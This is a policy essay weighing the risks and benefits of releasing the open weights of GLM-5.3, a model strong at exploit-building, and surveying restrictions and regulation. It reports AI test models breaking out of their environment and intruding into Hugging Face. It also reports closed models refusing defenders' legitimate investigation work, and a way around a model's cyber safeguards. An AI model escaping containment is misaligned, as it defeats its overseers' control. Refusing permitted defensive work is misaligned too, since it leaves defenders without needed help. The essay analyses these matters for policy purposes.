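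Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The model worked for a day, and the researcher spent less than an hour on it. In another test, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two flaws that were already public. That took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40. These tests show how much time the models can save security researchers who know what to ask for, but a beginner might not be able to do the same.

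GLM-5.3's safeguards did not hold in Anthropic's tests, while those on Claude did.

Running the full model takes a lot of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. At one byte per weight, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory. This probably keeps some amateurs from running it at home, but a criminal can rent the hardware. The $20.40 exploit also needed only the smaller version.

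GLM-5.3 was well ahead of earlier open models at building exploits, while gpt-oss was about level with existing open models on biology tests, so the release of GLM-5.3 added more to what attackers could do. Some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 was probably the best tool available to someone who couldn't pass the vetting.

GLM-5.3 also improved unevenly on GLM-5.2, gaining about 7 points at triggering flaws and 30 points at exploiting them. Attackers need an exploit to use a flaw, but defenders can often fix it without one.

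Exploits also have a defensive use, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Without that proof, somebody has to check each report by hand. The researchers who created CyberGym used AI to look for new flaws in 60 projects. According to noze, they got 759 crashes and confirmed nine new flaws after checking them, or about 84 crashes per flaw. A model that can pick out those nine would save defenders a lot of work.

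### The flaws that defenders found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the model, reports that Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The programme's members had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That was a valuable head start, but the figure counts flaws found, whether or not they were repaired, and a flaw remains as dangerous as before until someone repairs it.

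Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in Linux. Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 when noze checked it on 18 August. Z.ai had published details of 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 private, as researchers usually do until a fix is ready. Nearly 1,100 of the total were in the two most serious categories.

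These flaws are weak evidence for releasing GLM-5.3's weights, because the register listed them before the weights came out. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56 percent of them, and universities submitted many others. Some of these groups may have used earlier GLM models, which had open weights. But the register mostly shows what security professionals can do with a good model and a system for reporting flaws, and they can have both without open weights.

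Anthropic's researchers found the best-documented flaws discovered using GLM-5.3 itself. They reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainers and were preparing reports on others in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network devices.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

For a defender, finding a flaw is the start of a long process. Suppose a security team runs GLM-5.3 on a small open source library that reads image files, and the model reports a flaw. Someone has to confirm the flaw is real and report it privately to the library's maintainer. The maintainer then has to reproduce it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything and publish a new version.

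That protects only people who use the library directly. A company that built it into a printer has to put the new version into the printer's software, test it and release an update. Then the printer's owners have to install the update, and many never will.

An attacker has fewer steps to complete than a defender. The attacker has to find the flaw, build an exploit and reach a printer that still has the old version. A model speeds up the first two. It can also help defenders publish a fix sooner, but it does little to get owners to install it.

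Volunteer maintainers are one bottleneck. For example, a maintainer might have five hours a week for security and receive 30 reports, ten of them real. If each report takes two hours to check and each real flaw takes another four to fix, the work would take 100 hours, or 20 weeks, which would use up all of Glasswing's head start. If a model instead proved which ten were real and drafted the fixes, and the maintainer needed an hour to review each fix, the work would take two weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why maintainers who receive AI-written reports badly need AI to deal with them.

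Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who have long used patches to find flaws. In the honeypot study from 2002 and 2003, the first attack took 16 days on average, but GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to turn two public flaws into an exploit. If attackers can now work at that speed, a company that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of the month. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase.

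A successful search for flaws can leave some people worse off. When defenders repair thousands of flaws, the published repairs give attackers clues about those flaws. People who update quickly are safer, but attackers can use the clues against people who update slowly. Owners of old devices are in the worst position, because the manufacturer may have stopped making updates or gone out of business.

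### How many flaws defenders have to fix

An attacker needs only one way in, so fixing most of the flaws in a program may not help much. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and an attacker with a good model has an even chance of finding each one. If defenders have already fixed a share *d* of them, chosen independently of what the attacker finds, then:

chance that the attacker finds a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − *d*))²⁰

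If defenders have fixed half the flaws, the attacker's chance of success is still 99.7 percent. It falls to 64 percent if they have fixed 90 percent of the flaws, and to about 10 percent if they have fixed 99 percent. Most of the protection comes from fixing the last few flaws, which are probably the hardest to find.

This is too gloomy in two respects. It assumes that attackers and defenders find different flaws, but if both run GLM-5.3 on the same code, they'll probably find many of the same ones. In the extreme case, a defender who runs the model first and fixes everything it finds leaves nothing for an attacker who uses the same model. Many attacks also need several flaws. The browser exploit in Anthropic's test combined several, and fixing any one of them might have broken it.

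The risk from open weights therefore depends heavily on whether models find the same flaws. If they mostly do, a head start helps defenders a lot, and open weights are fairly safe for well-maintained software. If each search turns up new flaws, attackers can keep finding ways in for years.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A security incident at Hugging Face has become the favourite example of people who defend open models. In the week of 13 July 2026, the company discovered that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials its services used. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out the attack from start to finish.

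The security team wanted AI to help analyse what the intruder had done. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such an investigation involves giving a model real attack commands and exploits, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigators from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, where it went through more than 17,000 log entries, according to The Stack.

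On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion had come from its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to build exploits. The models had broken out of the test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI lost control of them even though it had kept their weights private.

The refusals are good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders when they urgently need help. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, similarly wrote that month that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models declined to, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks was arguing against restrictions on open models, and Hugging Face's business is hosting them, but Fortune's account of which models refused is specific enough to be credible.

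It's less clear that Hugging Face needed open weights. If Anthropic had approved the team in advance for a version with fewer safeguards, the team could probably have used that. But such approval only helps defenders who get it before a break-in. Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. SC Media reported that Hugging Face advised other defenders to test a model they can run on their own machines and have it ready.

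The case involved GLM-5.2, which was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits but still good enough to read logs. Defenders may get much of what they need for investigations from an open model that is less useful to attackers.

### Why attacks are hard to trace to a model

Evidence of attacks with open-weight models is harder to interpret than test scores. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open source AI agents, in the same week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. An agent is software that lets a model take actions, such as running commands. Open source agents can run on closed models, so an attack that uses them doesn't necessarily involve an open-weight model. The report also came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so it isn't evidence about the effects of their release.

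Even a careful investigator can't easily tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had the logs and plenty of experts, but it didn't know what had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Developers of closed models can find criminals in their own records, but nobody has such records for a downloaded model, so public reports will overstate closed models' share of criminal use.

Suppose GLM-5.3 had helped with 50 successful break-ins and investigators could identify the model in 2 percent of cases. The chance that they never identified it would be 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). With 500 break-ins, the chance would be about 1 in 24,000. On these assumptions, if investigators traced no attacks to the model, we could rule out hundreds of break-ins but not dozens.

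Harm from attacks may also take time to show, because intruders often stay hidden for months and criminals need time to adopt new tools. The FBI's difficulties with encryption took about 20 years to become serious. If few attacks came to light in autumn 2026, that would be some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks but very little evidence about 2027.

Measures that don't depend on identifying the model would be more useful. Honeypots can show whether attacks start sooner after a patch than they did before August, and insurers know whether more of their customers are losing money. But closed models were improving at the same time, so GLM-5.3 wouldn't be the only cause of a rise in attacks. Comparing attacks on software that GLM-5.3 can exploit with attacks on software that it can't would be closer to a fair test.

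### The case for releasing it

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open source developers and small security teams, not only to the customers of a few closed developers. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote when it announced GLM-5.3. "It must also have an open shield." Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it also started a programme called Open Source Shield to look for flaws in selected projects and give their maintainers access to a model.

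This is right about who needs help. But Z.ai can run Open Source Shield on its own servers, so the programme doesn't depend on publishing the weights. Z.ai also said it would reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it is hard to see how that could work once anyone can download and alter the model. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over later use.

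Z.ai took the risk seriously enough to hold the weights back for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but the maintainer with 100 hours of reports would get through only ten hours' worth in that time.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the open source database Redis, gives a stronger defence of open models on his blog, antirez. He thinks AI could cause human extinction, but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company while it tests a new model, as the Hugging Face intrusion did. He also worries that an employee with bad intentions could steal a closed model, which is only a few terabytes of data, before anyone has finished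 testing it. He argues that open models come out after testing and after similar closed models have been available for some time.

His point about accidents is good, and open weights have little to do with that danger. The argument about leaks is weaker, because someone who steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, whereas a public release makes it available to every criminal at once. Closed models as capable as GLM-5.3 existed before it, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos, which Baptista and Chen describe as Anthropic's Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards.

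His best argument is that maintainers outside a programme like Glasswing miss flaws they could otherwise find, while determined attackers still get access to the best models or train open ones to attack. He knows open source maintenance well, and the example of the overworked volunteer supports him. But by counting people who fine-tune open-weight models among the attackers, he also concedes that open weights help them.

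### The case against

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that most people were worrying about the wrong model even before GLM-5.3. He thinks no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a model can help them without being brilliant at exploits. It can help at many stages, from getting into a network to staying there and moving between machines. One criminal could supervise a team of AI agents, checking on them now and then, and no company would be monitoring them if the model ran on private machines.

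If Saxe is right, tests of exploit-building miss much of the danger, and a four-month gap in those tests matters less than whether anyone can see what the user is doing. The argument also makes GLM-5.3 look less like a turning point, since GLM-5.2 was already available for private use. Irregular's results support a more cautious view. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but failed to finish it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed the attack in only 3 of 13 scenarios. Criminals would therefore still have had to do much of the work themselves.

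OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code for any of the 41 V8 flaws. That argument was reasonable in August, but Anthropic's tests in September showed that GLM-5.3 could use V8 flaws to run its own code.

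Anthropic's position is milder than Brockman's. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious users can do, and that defenders can benefit from it too. Anthropic wants governments to test such models independently, including GLM-5.3's successors. A writer for Lawfare thinks the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals can't succeed, and wants governments to concentrate on tightening security in public and private systems. That advice is good even if the effort can succeed, because faster updates protect people against every attacker, including those who use closed models.

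### Facts that would settle it

Z.ai and Anthropic could show whether maintainers had enough time before the release by publishing how many of the flaws they found now have a fix, how long the fixes took and how many users have installed them. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 would have found far less to exploit if maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws before the end of August. If most were still unfixed, the release came too early for the people it was supposed to protect.

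Z.ai's argument also depends on whether small projects use GLM-5.3. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of the model in a month, but one user can download it many times, and it's impossible to tell from the count whether a user is a maintainer or a criminal. A survey of maintainers could show how many scan their code with GLM-5.3, and how many of those had asked a closed developer for access and been turned down. Sanfilippo would have a strong case if most had been turned down, but if hardly any had, trusted access would have served them nearly as well.

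Someone could also measure the overlap directly by running GLM-5.3 several times, along with one or two closed models, on the same well-maintained programs and comparing the flaws they find. This would cost little and show how much protection a defender gets by searching first.

Until there is such evidence, GLM-5.3 seems more likely than not to have helped attackers more than defenders in its first months. Its largest improvement was in exploits, and no model as capable had been available to the public without effective safeguards. Attackers can also act on a public flaw within a day, while many owners take weeks to install the fix. The balance could later shift towards defenders in software with active maintainers and automatic updates, such as browsers and phones, because each fix is permanent and free to copy. That shift is much less likely for products without support, such as a ten-year-old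 router whose manufacturer no longer exists.

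## Choosing which restrictions to keep

Besides publishing GLM-5.3 or keeping it on its own servers, Z.ai could have given maintainers a copy months before its release, left some material out of the training data, or tried to publish a version that was worse at building exploits. Each of these options would have kept some gains of openness and given up others. They also differ in whether the developer can reverse them later.

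### What waiting is worth

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

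Waiting is therefore valuable to a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Suppose it can publish now, or test for six months and then decide. If the model is safe, publishing now gives users an extra $0.5 billion of benefit. If it is dangerous, publishing it costs the public a net $10 billion. These numbers are invented. The table compares each outcome with publishing a safe model in six months.

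| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Gain of $0.5 billion | Loss of $10 billion, which nobody can undo |
| Test for six months, then decide | $0 | $0, because the developer never publishes |
| Test for six months while a rival publishes an equal model | Gain of about $0.5 billion from the rival's model | Loss of about $10 billion anyway |

If no rival is close, publishing now is better than waiting only when the chance of danger is below about 1 in 21 (0.5 ÷ 10.5), assuming the tests always find the danger. If they find it half the time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 11. If they never find it, or if nobody tests or repairs anything during the delay, waiting only deprives users of the model for six months.

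Once a rival has released its model, a careful developer has much less reason to wait, because the public gets about the same benefit and harm either way. The developer also loses customers while it waits. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the field to China.

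This argument is strong when an equally capable model really is about to appear, but a developer that wants to publish has a motive to believe that one is. In August 2026 no other open model was close to GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so Z.ai could not have relied on this argument.

### Delay and trusted access

A delayed release postpones the gains of openness but keeps almost all of them, and it gives defenders time to find flaws and install fixes. Delay helps much more against hacking than against biological attacks, because vaccines take much longer than software patches.

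Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for a volunteer maintainer with a long backlog. A better rule might be to delay release until most of the serious flaws that a model finds in widely used software have had a fix available for a month. The rule would also need a final date, because some software has no maintainer and would otherwise hold up the release forever.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that American AI companies publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators have passed each one. In return, the companies would get an exemption from antitrust law, which they want in order to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The schedule would let businesses plan around American releases, which now come irregularly. The institute admits that few models may qualify, because they would have to be strong enough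 to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

Timing makes this harder still. If open models trail closed ones by four months, a closed model whose weights are released a year after launch would be about eight months behind the best open model. Releasing it would add hardly any misuse, but people who want the strongest open model would choose another. It would still be useful to an American bank that won't use Chinese models.

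A developer can offer trusted access before publishing a model or instead of publishing it. The developer checks who its users are, gives them a model with fewer safeguards and monitors how they use it. Casper and colleagues list partial access before a full release among the useful safeguards, because a developer that sees an unexpected use can still change its plans. Approved defenders get the model's full ability, but they lose it if the developer withdraws access. Anonymous criminals have to steal an account or deceive the people vetting users, and some will succeed.

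The bigger weakness is that the list leaves people out. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to advanced models where appropriate. It doesn't mention the volunteers who maintain open source software, though it does set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help them a good deal. Any list also favours established people over unknown developers who could become the next Linus Torvalds.

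### Testing before release

Amodei wants mandatory tests in which testers would try to misuse a model as an attacker would, and someone would have the power to stop its release if it proved too useful for misuse. A model that passed could still be released openly, so the gains of openness would be lost mainly for models that failed.

Testing an open model only as the developer ships it reveals little, so testers have to fine-tune it themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for something else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened and standard tests often missed the change.

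Tests can fail because attackers keep learning after the release. Somebody may later find a better way to fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools, and a bad test result then comes too late to stop the release. Tests also fail when they bind only some developers.

Washington is still debating whether open models should face such tests. A Tech Policy Press article calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from rules that reduce risk. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues for keeping them exempt and only encouraging their developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat. It says federal agencies can adapt open models without depending on one vendor. That is a good reason to have open models, but an open model that has passed a test gives an agency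 the same independence.

Cost is a better objection, since a university that releases a small model can't pay for months of expert testing. But a short set of standard tests could clear most models in a day, so that only the few that score near the frontier would need the expert testing.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Trained refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the dangerous information. A developer can instead keep that information out of the training data. Software searches the training text for suspicious terms, a small model classifies the doubtful documents, and the developer drops whatever looks dangerous. If somebody later removes the refusals, the model will contain less of that information.

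The most encouraging result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and others, who trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered certain biology. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

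Leaving a subject out of an open model keeps every gain of openness for anyone who doesn't need that subject. A company that summarises customer reviews would be unaffected, but a vaccine researcher might have to use a closed model, or an open one from a less careful developer.

An attacker can still put information that was filtered out of the training data into the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous material supplied this way. This helps an expert who knows which papers to fetch more than a novice who doesn't, so filtering probably protects most against misuse by novices.

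Even a filter that catches 99 percent of a million dangerous documents also misses 10,000. Larger models learn more from each document, and researchers don't know whether they will need stricter filters. Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers seldom report how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

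Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science lasts better than removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. It is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking. An attacker needs largely the same knowledge to exploit a flaw as a programmer needs to avoid writing one, so a model that had never read about security flaws would probably write less secure software.

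Another approach keeps the dangerous knowledge but confines it to a part of the model that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and others, tested this on biology. Normally, any training example can change any weight. Shilov and colleagues reserved some weights for biology and let text labelled as biology change only those. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and left most of its other knowledge in place. With a single training run, a developer could publish the trimmed model and keep the complete one for vetted laboratories.

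The method handled mislabelled text better than filtering did. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common technique for making a trained model forget. But the models were small and trained on English Wikipedia, and even seven times as many steps may still be few. Knowledge of how to build exploits would be much harder to confine than knowledge of biology, because it draws on nearly everything a model knows about programming.

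Data removal looks like the best option for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from other knowledge and delaying a model's release achieves little. It is much less promising for hacking, where delay and early access for maintainers can do more.

### Licence terms and export controls

A licence can forbid certain uses of a model and still let everyone download, adapt and run it. Such a licence restrains companies with lawyers and reputations, but not criminals, and it may not restrain foreign governments. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

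Licence terms might work better on the hosts that serve most users of large open models. A large host would probably obey a licence that required it to block dangerous requests. This would make casual misuse a little harder, though a serious attacker could still rent servers and run the model themselves.

Export controls work on things that are hard to copy, and the fight over encryption showed how badly they work on code. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still help if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. A US rule of January 2025 reflected the difficulty of controlling what is easily copied. It would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it left out open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to the law firm Sandler,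 Travis & Rosenberg. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule that May, before anyone could tell whether it worked.

Chips are an obvious place to apply controls because they can't be downloaded. Limiting them slows the training of new models and leaves users free to run the ones they have. The Lawfare article calls the US chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Chinese developers could also get around them by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department didn't issue a rule on this until 16 November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

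Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open-weight releases. The extra time is useful if defenders use it to install fixes. But the controls also lead to fewer strong open models later, because most of them come from the companies the controls are meant to slow.

### The costs of gatekeepers

Trusted access, mandatory tests and export controls all let somebody block access to a model. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

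Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same. This is the company's own account, and the government may have known more. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation that lets officials demand a licence for specific exports. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the export rules as a strained fit, and a Lawfare article questions whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Even if these objections are right, a court could not have ruled on them until long after customers lost the models that evening.

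Mythos 5 returned two weeks later for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Gatekeepers also cause everyday problems. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad because the model refused some legitimate work. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch people who get around the safeguards, which some hospitals couldn't accept.

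Restrictions also give power to the people who decide who gets access. A company with early access to the best model has an advantage over competitors still waiting for approval, so the official who chooses which companies get it can reward friends or punish critics. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI agreed in June, under government pressure, to limit its GPT-5.6 models at first to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

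Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Any process for blocking releases should meet at least those conditions. A developer needs to know the standard in advance, get an answer by a fixed date and be able to appeal to a court, which the encryption rules of the 1990s didn't allow.

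The drawbacks of restrictions are also a reason to keep few of them. A bank that wants a backup in case of a shutdown needs a decent open model, but not the one that is best at building exploits. The same is true of most customers who want low prices or data privacy. A rule that tested only the strongest models, and delayed or limited the abilities of those that failed, would preserve most of these benefits. It would do more harm to small security teams and independent researchers, who sometimes need the strongest abilities, so they should be the first to get trusted access.

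### The rules in December 2026

No federal rule requires an American developer to get approval before publishing weights. The executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order says this section does not authorise mandatory licensing of a model's development, publication or release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other powers against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only.

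On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the details of its framework, which it did not plan to publish. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework as saying it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, although the government might review them after a leap in ability. The framework doesn't cover Chinese developers either. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

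The exemption for open models is backwards, because a company can repair or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. If the government has time to test only a few models before release, it should start with the most capable open ones. The mistake matters less while the strongest open models come from China, but will matter more if American developers catch up.

Congress has passed nothing that changes this. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would promote American open models. According to the sponsor's press release, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models, assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons of the two groups. The subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, and PolicySoup's *H.R.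 10152* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it, and her party will control both houses of Congress from January.

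The US government has not restricted the use of Chinese open models either. In November, officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. One such company, Airbnb, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs Chinese models only through American providers.

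The European Union comes closest to requiring tests of strong open models. Its AI Act excuses free and open source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear documentation because developers can't easily monitor published weights.

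According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to recall a model, but a recall would achieve little once the weights are public.

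China has the most influence over the supply of open models and has so far allowed their release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reasons that Beijing must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because it could have stopped them. The releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and help startups attract money and talent when they have too few chips to serve many customers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because people in China already communicate under heavy surveillance. Webster thinks that cyber threats to Chinese interests could change it.

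On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

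GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 should therefore stay available, but companies may need a licence to publish new models of the listed kinds. Beijing may grant every licence, but if it began to refuse them, most of the strongest open models would no longer be released, and developers elsewhere could no longer say that a Chinese rival was about to publish an equally capable model anyway.
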